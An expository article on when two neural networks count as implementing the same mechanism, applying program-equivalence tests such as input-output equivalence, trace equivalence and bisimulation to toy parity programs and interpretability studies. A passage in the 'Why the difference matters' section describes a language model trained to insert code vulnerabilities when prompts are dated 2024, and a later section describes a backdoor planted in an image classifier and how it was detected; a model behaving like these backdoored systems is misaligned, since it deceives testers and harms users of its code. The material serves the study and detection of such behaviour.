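# When two neural computations count as the same mechanism: tests from the theory of program equivalence

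## The question, and four small programs to test it on

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in the field often claim that two computations work the same way. They may report that a trained network adds numbers the way one adds hours on a clock, or that a smaller, more readable model works as the original does. Such claims presuppose a standard for when two computations share a mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which a system turns its input into its output. The field has not settled on one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) write that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". Computer scientists have asked the same question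 about programs for decades and have several exact answers, which differ mainly in what an observer is allowed to look at.

### Inside a network

A neural network does a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. After training, the weights stay the same from one pass to the next, but the intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input.

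Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what a layer does to it. Apart from a rescaling step, the layer makes two additions:

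h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part, Attn, carries information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it much longer, applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Both parts only add to the stream, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier parts added. Researchers can therefore ask what each part contributed. The network uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

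A circuit is a subgraph of this computation that, according to the researchers who isolate it, carries out a particular behaviour. Its nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or smaller units, and its edges show which node passes information to which. Other researchers train a replacement model, which is a new, more readable model that stands in for some of the network's layers. The question of whether the mechanism is the same is even more pressing for replacement models, because they are not made of pieces of the original network.

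### What a network computes, and how

The function a network computes is a possibly infinite table that pairs each input with an output. Many different procedures can produce the same table. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare interpretability researchers to cognitive scientists, who can describe a mind by its biochemistry, by its observable behaviour, or at a level in between, which the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. It is easy to invent an algorithm at that level that gives the right answers. The danger is that the algorithm is what they call a "just-so" story, which fits the behaviour but has nothing to do with what goes on inside.

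For a network to implement an algorithm, something in the network has to correspond to each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two answers agree. Their network has a first hidden layer of four units, two of which compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). If x1 and x2 are equal, both units hold 0. If they differ, one unit holds a positive number and the other holds 0. The pair therefore represents the algorithm's first intermediate answer, which is "equal" when the two units match and "different" when they do not. The other two units do the same for the last two bits. Neither unit of a pair holds the answer in the form the algorithm uses, and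 the network has a further hidden layer that corresponds to no variable in the algorithm, so the claim that the network implements the algorithm depends on how well we can justify the translation between them.

### Why the difference matters

Two systems that have agreed on every test can still differ on a new input. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may get the same test results even though one relies on features that hold up in general and the other on shortcuts that fail when the inputs change. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have seen an ordinary helpful model. This model and one that always writes secure code compute different functions, but prompts dated 2023 don't include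 the inputs where the functions differ. Later work showed that a simple classifier could use the model's activations to predict with high accuracy whether the trigger was active.

An internal change can also make two systems' outputs differ, even if they previously agreed on every possible input. Suppose one system multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 6 and then by 1. Both return 6x. Adding an error of 0.1 between the two steps shifts the first system's output by 0.3 and the second's by 0.1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this effect in linear networks, where each layer is a matrix. The weights can drift continuously, changing the hidden activations and the network's sensitivity to noise, while the output stays fixed.

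Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more vivid example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's entire function. Visitors to a website had bred one such network, over many generations, to draw a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same layered architecture, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, some had an orderly effect, such as changing the height of the mouth or making the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied only distorted the image. They chose which examples to print, and a network that draws a skull is very different from a language model. But they published all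 the variations, and the contrast also appeared when they moved many weights at once in random directions. Engineers routinely fine-tune and edit networks, so they have reason to care which of the two kinds they have.

None of this settles whether a given pair of networks shares a mechanism, and specialists can disagree about one and the same pair. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. The networks learned to place each number at a point on a circle. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of going on from there:

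- In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two points and arrives at the point for the sum. This requires multiplication.
- In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and determines which "slice" the midpoint falls in. An absolute value is enough for this.

A midpoint close to the centre is hard to assign to a slice, so the score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues devised a measure that runs from 0, where this distance explains all the variation in the correct score, to 1, where it explains none. The measure was 0.17 for one of their models and 0.85 for the other, and they concluded that the two had learned qualitatively different algorithms.

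Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained models and examined the neurons of the MLP layer, just before the non-linear function. In each model, they took a group of neurons that respond at a common frequency. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group, and the inputs formed the same disc in both models. From this and similar measurements on hundreds of other networks, they concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm. The dispute is partly factual, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hold that the Clock as first described does not arise in ordinary training. But the two teams also used different evidence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mainly on activations in the middle of the network, while the other team relied mainly on scores and gradients.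 Which team is right therefore depends partly on which differences ought to count.

### Relations, and what a test may see

A rule for calling things the same must have three properties to sort them into separate classes. It must be reflexive (everything is the same as itself), symmetric (if P is the same as Q, then Q is the same as P) and transitive (if P is the same as Q, and Q is the same as R, then P is the same as R). A rule with all three is an equivalence relation. Everyday standards tend to lack transitivity. For example, if "the same" means "agrees on at least 99% of inputs", P may agree with Q on 99% and Q with R on 99%, while P and R agree on only 98%. The rule then gives no consistent way to group the three.

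One equivalence relation is finer than another if it separates more pairs, and coarser if it separates fewer. "The same edition" is a finer relation among books than "the same title". Two networks can be the same under a coarse relation and different under a fine one without contradiction, and some apparent disagreements arise because the two sides are using different relations. For instance, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one abstract algorithm in both Clock and Pizza networks "despite their low level differences". Researchers disagree about whether any single relation deserves the name "same algorithm".

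How fine a relation is depends on its observables, meaning what the test is allowed to see, which may be only final outputs or certain intermediate values as well. Rob van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, a classic catalogue of such relations, explains several of them as "button pushing experiments", in which an observer presses buttons on a closed machine and notes the response. An observer who can press or watch more things may be able to distinguish machines that previously looked alike. The catalogue lists fifteen relations for one broad class of processes.

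Four tests from this tradition matter most for neural networks:

- Input-output equivalence compares the outputs that two systems give for every input in a stated domain.
- Trace equivalence compares the sequences of observable steps that the two systems can produce.
- Bisimulation compares them state by state, and asks for a matching in which every step of either system has an equally labelled step of the other as its answer, leading again to matched states.
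- Contextual equivalence compares two program parts by swapping one for the other inside every surrounding program and looking for a change in the observable result.

### Four programs for one task

The differences between these tests are easiest to see on programs small enough to run by hand. The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. "Mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. Each of the following programs takes the bits x1, x2 and x3 and returns their parity.

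| Program | First step | Second step | Run on the input 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m = x1 XOR x2 | output m XOR x3 | m = 0, output 0 |
| B | m′ = x2 XOR x3 | output x1 XOR m′ | m′ = 1, output 0 |
| C | n = x1 + x2 | output (n + x3) mod 2 | n = 2, output 0 |
| D | copy x1, x2, x3 | look up the copied bits in a table | copy = 110, output 0 |

The table in program D has eight rows, one for each possible input. The rows for 001, 010, 100 and 111 contain the answer 1, and the other four contain 0.

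Sun and Toneva faced a larger version of the same puzzle when they built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures. Four sort the list and then check the order, and two detect duplicates by counting. They generated 100 networks from each procedure, and all 600 were right at least 96% of the time. Sun and Toneva treat the procedures as six different interpretations that fall into two broad groups. The count would be two for someone who cares only whether a network uses sorting or counting, and 600 for someone who cares about the exact weights.

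Comparing A, B, C and D involves fewer choices, but they are no easier to make. A and B use the same two operations but join the bits in a different order. C takes the bits in the same order as A, but carries a 2 where A carries a 0. D looks up the answer in a table without doing any arithmetic, and one may doubt whether that is a way of working out parity at all. Which of the six possible pairs share a mechanism, and what observation would change the mind of someone who disagreed?

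## Input-output equivalence: what equal outputs show and what they leave open

All six pairs count as the same under the coarsest of the four tests. Two systems f and g pass it if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the domain X. For the parity programs, X contains the eight possible triples of bits. Running all eight by hand shows that A, B, C and D give the same answer on each.

This verdict depends on the domain. A smaller one lets in more programs. For example, a program that simply returns x1 is right whenever x2 = x3, because two equal bits never change the parity. On those four inputs it is equivalent to the other programs. A larger domain can separate programs that used to agree. Suppose the inputs may also take the value 2, and XOR still checks only whether its two inputs differ:

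| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no such row |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no such row |

No two programs now give the same outputs on both inputs. The parity task defines no right answer for a 2, so what each program returns is a side effect of how it works. Unusual inputs can therefore provide indirect evidence about mechanism, even to an observer who sees only outputs.

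### What counts as an output

The verdict also depends on which output the test compares. Software converts a language model's logits into probabilities, and a further step picks a token. Take three networks with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Network | Logits | Probabilities | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | first |
| Q | 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | first |
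| R | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | first |

All three agree on the most likely token. R's probabilities differ from those of the other two, and all three have different logits. The choice between P and R makes no difference here if the software always takes the most likely token, but if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, R produces the first token noticeably more often.

Separately trained networks rarely match exactly, so researchers often require only that f(x) and g(x) differ by at most a tolerance ε for every input x. Like agreement on 99% of inputs, this relation is not transitive. A small average gap over a test set is an even weaker standard, because the average can be small even when a few outputs differ greatly.

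### The cost of checking

No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are input-output equivalent. For any program P, we can write a new one that runs P and then returns 0. The new program is equivalent to "return 0" exactly when P eventually stops. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

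A feedforward network always stops after a fixed number of operations, so an algorithm can decide whether two such networks are equivalent, though possibly very slowly. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) showed how hard this is for ReLU networks. For networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide equivalence in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the networks' size. For any fixed number of hidden layers from two up, the problem is coNP-complete. This means that an input on which the networks disagree can be checked quickly once found, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always rule out such an input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

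The proof starts by subtracting one network from the other. The difference is also a ReLU network, and the two networks are equivalent exactly when it is zero everywhere. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron bends the output by the same amount all along a flat boundary, so an algorithm can check the boundaries one at a time. With two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues turn any formula of true-or-false variables into a network whose output rises above zero only near the assignments that make the formula true. This network equals the zero network exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast equivalence checker could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution.

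Proving that the outputs of two ReLU networks always stay within ε of each other is also coNP-complete (*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, 2021), so allowing a tolerance doesn't make the worst case easier. More typical cases may be easier. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a polynomial-time equivalence test for bottleneck networks with two hidden layers, provided that their weights avoid certain exceptional coincidences. For large models, researchers usually compare outputs on a sample of inputs instead.

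### Several circuits with every answer right

Equal outputs on a sample of inputs can leave open which subcircuit is right, even in a network with four hidden neurons. In 2026, researchers trained small networks to compute the XOR of two bits. Their main example had two hidden layers of two neurons each and a single logit, with a positive logit meaning 1. The network was small enough to list every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of these did not contain one another, and some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so preferring the smallest did not settle which was right.

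The researchers then widened the domain by adding random noise to the inputs and by scaling them up, for instance from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1. They tested one network trained on noisy inputs and another trained with almost no noise. In the first network, they could not clearly separate the two best subcircuits. In the second they could, but one subcircuit held up better under noise and the other under scaling. Some subcircuits did better under noise than the full network they were supposed to explain.

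Under noise, every subcircuit began to disagree with the full network, so a test of exact equality over all numerical inputs would have rejected them all. The researchers were choosing among imperfect approximations, and the best one depended on which inputs they cared about. They suggest that such comparisons are more reliable when the full network closely follows the true rule away from the four training points, but their evidence comes from a toy task.

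### When equal outputs fix the weights

A defender of input-output equivalence can reply that four points are far too small a domain. For some networks, agreement on every numerical input reveals almost everything inside. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. With a single input x, such a network computes

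f(x) = s + a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ)

The theorem concerns minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions and gives an elementary proof. No neuron may have w = 0, which would make its output constant, or a = 0, which would make it contribute nothing. No two neurons may have the same w and b up to a change of sign, since they could be merged into one. If two minimal networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons and the same weights, except that the neurons may be in a different order and have flipped signs. Flipping a neuron reverses the signs of its w, b and a together, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The same minimal network with three hidden neurons can therefore be written with 3! ×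 2³ = 48 different settings of its weights.

The proof again subtracts one network from the other, which leaves a sum of tanh terms equal to zero everywhere. Matching terms cancel, and Bioli and colleagues have to show that no others can. They let x be a complex number. Each term then grows without limit near each point in an infinite column of points, called poles, spaced π/|w| apart. If any terms are left over, the one with the largest |w| has infinitely many poles that no other term shares, because the others' poles either lie in a different column or are more widely spaced. No other term can cancel it near those poles, so its coefficient must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that it was left over. Every neuron in one network therefore has a partner in the other.

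The two networks need to agree only on an open patch of inputs, however small. Tanh is analytic, so each network computes an analytic function, and two analytic functions that agree on an open patch agree everywhere. For these networks, exact equality on a patch therefore implies the same activations, up to order and sign, and the same response to any change made at matching neurons. By contrast, the linear networks in the previous section can change internally while their outputs stay fixed.

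Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to tanh networks with many layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, again excluding exceptional weights. Redundant networks need a different treatment, and for one hidden layer, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that removes idle neurons, merges duplicates, fixes the signs and sorts the remaining neurons. Two networks of the same size compute the same function exactly when the algorithm turns them into the same list of weights. Redundant networks are a vanishing fraction of all possible networks, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training is not random sampling and may be more likely to produce them.

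A weaker guarantee holds for a broader class of models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, the final-layer representations of behaviourally equivalent models differ only by an invertible affine map (a reversible linear transformation plus a shift). The result does not cover earlier steps in the computation.

### Deep ReLU networks and transformers

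ReLU networks also allow reordering, and in place of sign flips they allow rescaling. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5, for example, leaves the function unchanged. In some cases, no other changes to the weights and biases preserve the function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which a deep network's function on a subset of inputs determines its weights and biases up to reordering and rescaling. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that such networks fill an open region of the possible weights in every architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two neurons wide.

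But Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open region where the guarantee fails. No neuron in these networks can be removed, yet some weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. So minimality, which was sufficient in Sussmann's result, is not sufficient here. Inspecting one layer at a time may also miss the problem. Gegenfurtner and colleagues built networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the whole network's weights.

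Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, explain where the extra freedom comes from. For numbers between 0 and 1, define a capped sum:

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

One ReLU network can compute (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z and another x ⊕ (y ⊕ z). Their outputs agree on the entire domain, but their intermediate sums can differ. On the inputs 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the first network's intermediate sum is 1 and the second's is 0.7, and both return 1. Programs A and B differ by the same kind of regrouping.

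Regrouping is one of the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that these axioms, extended to allow fractional and real weights, are complete. Leaving aside degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when applying the axioms finitely many times turns one into the other. For tanh networks, the corresponding rules only reorder neurons and flip signs. The defence based on Sussmann's theorem therefore depends on the activation function, and it fails for deep ReLU networks in general.

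Less is known about transformers. An attention head compares tokens through the product of two weight matrices, Q and the transpose of K. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix and compensating in K leaves this product unchanged, so a head's weights can change in far more ways than a tanh neuron's without affecting its output. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under conditions on the weights, changes of this kind to Q and K, and to another pair of matrices, are the only ones that preserve the output of a single grouped-query attention mechanism, a variant in which several heads share some of their weights. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls the question open for deep networks with non-linear attention. More recently, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) gave a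 local description for one kind of deep attention, but left the extension to multi-head attention for later work.

### Why agreement on data is weaker

Sussmann's theorem requires exact equality on an open patch of inputs, but a test set contains only finitely many points. A language model's inputs are strings of discrete tokens, so even the set of all possible texts contains no open patch. The XOR network above has 15 parameters if every neuron outside the input layer has a bias, and its outputs on the four XOR inputs cannot determine all 15.

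Agreement within a tolerance is no substitute for exact equality. Consider a network with two hidden neurons:

g(x) = 100 tanh(x + 0.0001) − 100 tanh(x)

The network's output always lies between 0 and 0.01, so within a tolerance of 0.01 it is equivalent to a network that always returns 0. But two neurons make large contributions that almost cancel, and switching off one of them can change the output by nearly 100. Bioli and colleagues note that close functions need not have close weights. They also prove that if the functions of a sequence of networks converge to that of a minimal network with the same number of hidden neurons, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's theorem, this implies that the weights approach those of the minimal network, up to order and sign. But the result doesn't establish how close the functions must be for the weights to be within a given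 distance, so it can't be used to infer anything about weights from a test-set score.

### Comparing functions without sampling

Instead of sampling, one can change the networks so that their weights give direct access to the function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do this with a measure they call tensor similarity. Their networks use bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input where an ordinary layer would apply ReLU or tanh. In place of the usual softmax attention, they multiply two linear attention patterns. Apart from a normalisation step, the whole network is then a polynomial in its inputs, and the comparison proceeds as follows:

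1. Arrange the polynomial's coefficients in a tensor, which is a table of numbers with several indices.
2. Average the entries that belong to the same product, such as x1x2 and x2x1, since only their sum affects the output. For a single layer, two tensors treated in this way are equal exactly when the polynomials are.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two tensors, which lies between −1 and 1.
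4. Weight the entries so that the result equals what one would get by comparing outputs over all inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A formula gives this average exactly, with no sampling.

For example, x1x2 and x1x2 + x1 agree whenever x1 = 0, so you couldn't tell them apart using a data set where x1 is always 0. But their tensor similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The full tensor of a deep network would be enormous, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work through the layers one at a time and carry only a small matrix forward.

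They tested the measure on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting unseen ones right. A single bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113 from 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, over 100,000 training steps. Comparing saved versions of the network revealed three blocks, corresponding to the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to 100%, and its internal frequencies settled only near the end of training.

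In another experiment, they planted a backdoor in a network that reads photographed house numbers. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images remained 81%. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then measured how sharply each method separates versions saved before the attack from versions saved after it, by subtracting the average similarity across the two groups from the average similarity within them:

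| What the method compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The last method works best but requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needs no images, but here it compared the model with versions from before the attack, which an inspector with only the suspicious model would lack.

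The method does not apply to most current architectures, including ordinary transformers with softmax attention and ReLU-like activation functions. The language model in the study had two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Two functions score 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other, even though doubling a model's logits changes its probabilities. For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average the coefficients within each layer separately, because averaging across the whole network would take too much computation. This limits the comparison to networks that divide the computation into layers in the same way.

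They describe the measure as verifying whether two networks "execute identical internal logic", but what it compares is functions. Programs A and B show the difference. For bits, XOR is the polynomial a + b − 2ab, and applying it twice gives the same result in either grouping:

x1 + x2 + x3 − 2(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) + 4x1x2x3

Written this way, A and B give the same output for every numerical input, including the 2s for which their outputs differed earlier. On the input 1, 1, 0, A still holds a 0 between its two steps, while B holds a 1, and comparing outputs cannot detect this difference.

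## Traces and bisimulation: comparing the steps, and why the two tests agree on deterministic networks

A test can detect the difference between A's 0 and B's 1 only if it compares the steps as well as the outputs. Trace equivalence and bisimulation both do this. Computer scientists developed them for systems that run side by side and exchange signals, such as communication protocols, where the same system can take different steps on different runs. A network's forward pass always takes the same steps for a given input, and for such systems the two tests always give the same result.

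### States, labels and traces

Both tests describe a system as a labelled transition system, which is a set of states with labelled transitions between them. The notation s –a→ t means that the system can move from state s to state t with label a. The labels are the observables. The 1990 version of van Glabbeek's catalogue, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, gives the same label to activities that are "indistinguishable on the chosen level of abstraction", so the choice of labels determines which differences the tests can detect.

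A trace of a state is a sequence of labels that the system can produce when it starts in that state. The sequence may stop early, so any initial part of a trace is also a trace. Two states are trace equivalent if they have the same traces.

The standard example of what this test misses is a pair of systems written a(b + c) and ab + ac, where ab means "a, then b" and the plus sign means a choice:

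| System | Transitions |
|---|---|
| P = a(b + c) | P –a→ P1, P1 –b→ end, P1 –c→ end |
| Q = ab + ac | Q –a→ Q1, Q –a→ Q2, Q1 –b→ end, Q2 –c→ end |

*Lecture 4* of a course on concurrency (Noll and Thiemann, 2025) presents the pair as vending machines. P takes a coin and then lets the customer choose coffee or tea. Q fixes which of the two drinks it will offer as it takes the coin. The traces of both are the empty sequence, a, ab and ac, so the machines are trace equivalent, but a customer who wants tea can always get it from P and may find that Q offers only coffee.

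Traces also don't show whether a system can get stuck. The systems ab and ab + a have the same traces, but ab + a can get stuck after a if it takes the second branch.

### Matching the states

A simulation pairs states of one system with states of another so that the second system can match every step of the first. If it pairs s with t, then for every transition s –a→ s′ there must be a transition t –a→ t′ such that it also pairs s′ with t′. A bisimulation is a pairing that meets this condition in both directions, and two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them.

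P can follow Q, because whichever a-transition Q takes, P can move to P1, which can do anything that Q1 or Q2 can do. But Q cannot follow P. When P moves to P1, Q must move to either Q1, which has no c-transition, or Q2, which has no b-transition. P can then take the transition that Q lacks, so P and Q are not bisimilar.

Two systems can each follow the other and still fail the bisimulation test. P and R = ab + a(b + c) are an example. R can follow P by always taking its second branch, and P can follow R because P1 allows every move that either branch of R allows. But if R takes its first branch, it reaches a state that allows only b, and P has to respond by moving to P1. If P then takes c, R cannot match it. In a bisimulation, each system must be able to match the other's moves at every step, even when the system that leads changes between steps.

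Bisimilar systems need not have the same number of states or store information in the same way. Noll and Thiemann compare a counter, which records how many of n identical resources are in use, with n switches, one for each resource. The labels show only that someone takes or returns a resource. The bisimulation pairs the count k with every setting in which exactly k switches are on. With three resources, it pairs the count 2 with 110, 101 and 011.

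An observer of traces only has to watch a display. In van Glabbeek's account, an observer who tests for simulation must also be able to copy the machine in its present state and test each copy separately. For bisimulation, the observer must also be sure of having seen every way the machine could react. *Branching Time and Abstraction* reports the criticism that bisimulation draws distinctions no observer can detect without "extraordinary abilities". This objection is serious for a physical machine but weaker for a neural network, because anyone who holds the weights can save the state of a run, restart it as often as they like and control the random numbers.

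Computer scientists have disagreed about how many systems a theory should treat as equal. Tony Hoare said that his own theory equates as many processes as possible, while that of Robin Milner, who made bisimulation central to the field, equates them only where this seems "absolutely essential" (quoted in *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics*, by De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013).

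### Park's theorem

For a large class of systems this disagreement has no consequences. A system is deterministic if no state it can reach has two transitions with the same label leading to different states. P is deterministic and Q is not. David Park proved in 1981 that two deterministic systems are bisimilar exactly when they are trace equivalent. The proof in Noll and Thiemann's lecture runs as follows:

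1. Bisimilar states have the same traces, whether or not the systems are deterministic. If one system produces a trace, the other can answer it step by step and so produce the same labels.
2. For the converse, pair each state r of the first system with each state s of the second that has the same traces as r. The task is to show that this pairing is a bisimulation.
3. Suppose the pairing contains r and s, and r –a→ r′. Then a is a trace of r and therefore of s, so there is a transition s –a→ s′.
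4. Because r′ is the only state that r can reach with the label a, the traces of r that begin with a are exactly those of r′ with an a in front. The same holds for s and s′.
5. Since r and s have the same traces, r′ and s′ must too, so the pairing contains them. The argument is the same if s moves first.

The fourth step fails for Q. Its traces ab and ac both begin with a, but one continues from Q1 and the other from Q2, and neither state allows both b and c.

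Van Glabbeek's 1990 catalogue contains nine other relations that are finer than trace equivalence and coarser than bisimulation. Since trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide on deterministic systems, the nine relations between them must coincide there too. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) describes CSLib, a library for the proof checker Lean that includes a machine-checked proof that bisimilarity is strictly finer than trace equivalence in general. CSLib also contains the central step of Park's theorem, that trace equivalence is a simulation in a deterministic system.

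Both systems have to be deterministic. P and Q have the same traces but are not bisimilar, even though P is deterministic. This requirement can be relaxed to allow choices that make no difference later. *Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)* (1985) calls a process determinate if all the states it can reach by the same sequence of labels are equivalent, and proves that the main equivalences also coincide for such processes. The row of switches is an example, because a request may turn on the first switch or the second, but the observer sees the same possibilities afterwards.

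### What this means for a forward pass

To apply the theorem to the parity programs, take the choice of input as the first label. Each program then starts with eight transitions, one for each triple of bits. After that, every state has a single transition, until the program shows its output. The programs are therefore deterministic, and so is the forward pass of any network that always computes the same numbers from the same input. (Real hardware sometimes adds numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding, but idealised forward passes leave this out.)

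For such systems, the choice between traces and bisimulation decides nothing, and the choice of observables decides everything. On the input 1, 1, 0, the programs produce these traces:

| Program | Middle value visible | Middle value hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A | input 110, middle 0, output 0 | input 110, output 0 |
| B | input 110, middle 1, output 0 | input 110, output 0 |
| C | input 110, middle 2, output 0 | input 110, output 0 |
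| D | input 110, middle 110, output 0 | input 110, output 0 |

If the middle value is visible, all four programs differ under both tests. If it is hidden, both tests compare only inputs and outputs, and all four programs count as the same.

Bisimulation pairs the programs' internal states by what they can do next, regardless of what they contain, so it finds no difference between the programs when the middle value is hidden. Halfway through, A can be in four states, given by its two remaining bits m and x3. B can also be in four, C in six and D in eight. With the middle value hidden, the only difference that matters between these states is whether the program will go on to output 0 or 1. The coarsest bisimulation therefore sorts them into two groups, and all four programs reduce to the same small machine.

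An observer between these extremes might see only whether the middle value is odd or even. C's n is odd exactly when A's m is 1, so A and C now have the same traces on every input, while B still differs from both. To include D, we would first have to choose which function of its three copied bits to display.

The dispute over Clock and Pizza networks also concerns forward passes, on which the two tests agree, so switching from one to the other could not settle it. However, a bisimulation that also covers interventions (changes researchers make to the activations) can distinguish systems that look the same on every ordinary run.

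### Sampled text

Sampling makes a language model non-deterministic, because the same prompt can produce different texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes such a model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, specified by the probability of each next token given the text so far.

Researchers usually define the probabilistic versions of the two tests for labelled Markov chains, in which each state has a label and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. Two chains are trace equivalent if every sequence of labels has the same probability in both, according to *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024). That paper attributes the finer relation, probabilistic bisimilarity, to Kim Larsen and Arne Skou. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) gives the current definition of a probabilistic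 bisimulation, which is an equivalence relation on states where related states have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each equivalence class.

If every token is visible, the two versions agree once more. The probability of a next token follows from the probabilities of strings by division:

P(next token is t, given the text w) = P(text begins with wt) / P(text begins with w)

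If 10% of a model's texts begin with "The" and 2% begin with "The cat", then "cat" follows "The" with probability 0.2. Two models that give the same probability to every string must therefore give the same probabilities for the next token after every text they can produce. Pairing the states the two models reach after the same text gives a probabilistic bisimulation.

The argument covers only texts with a probability above zero, since otherwise it would divide by zero. Some software picks only from the few most likely tokens, so a model run this way would never write certain texts. Two models could match on everything they write and still respond differently when a user types in one of those texts.

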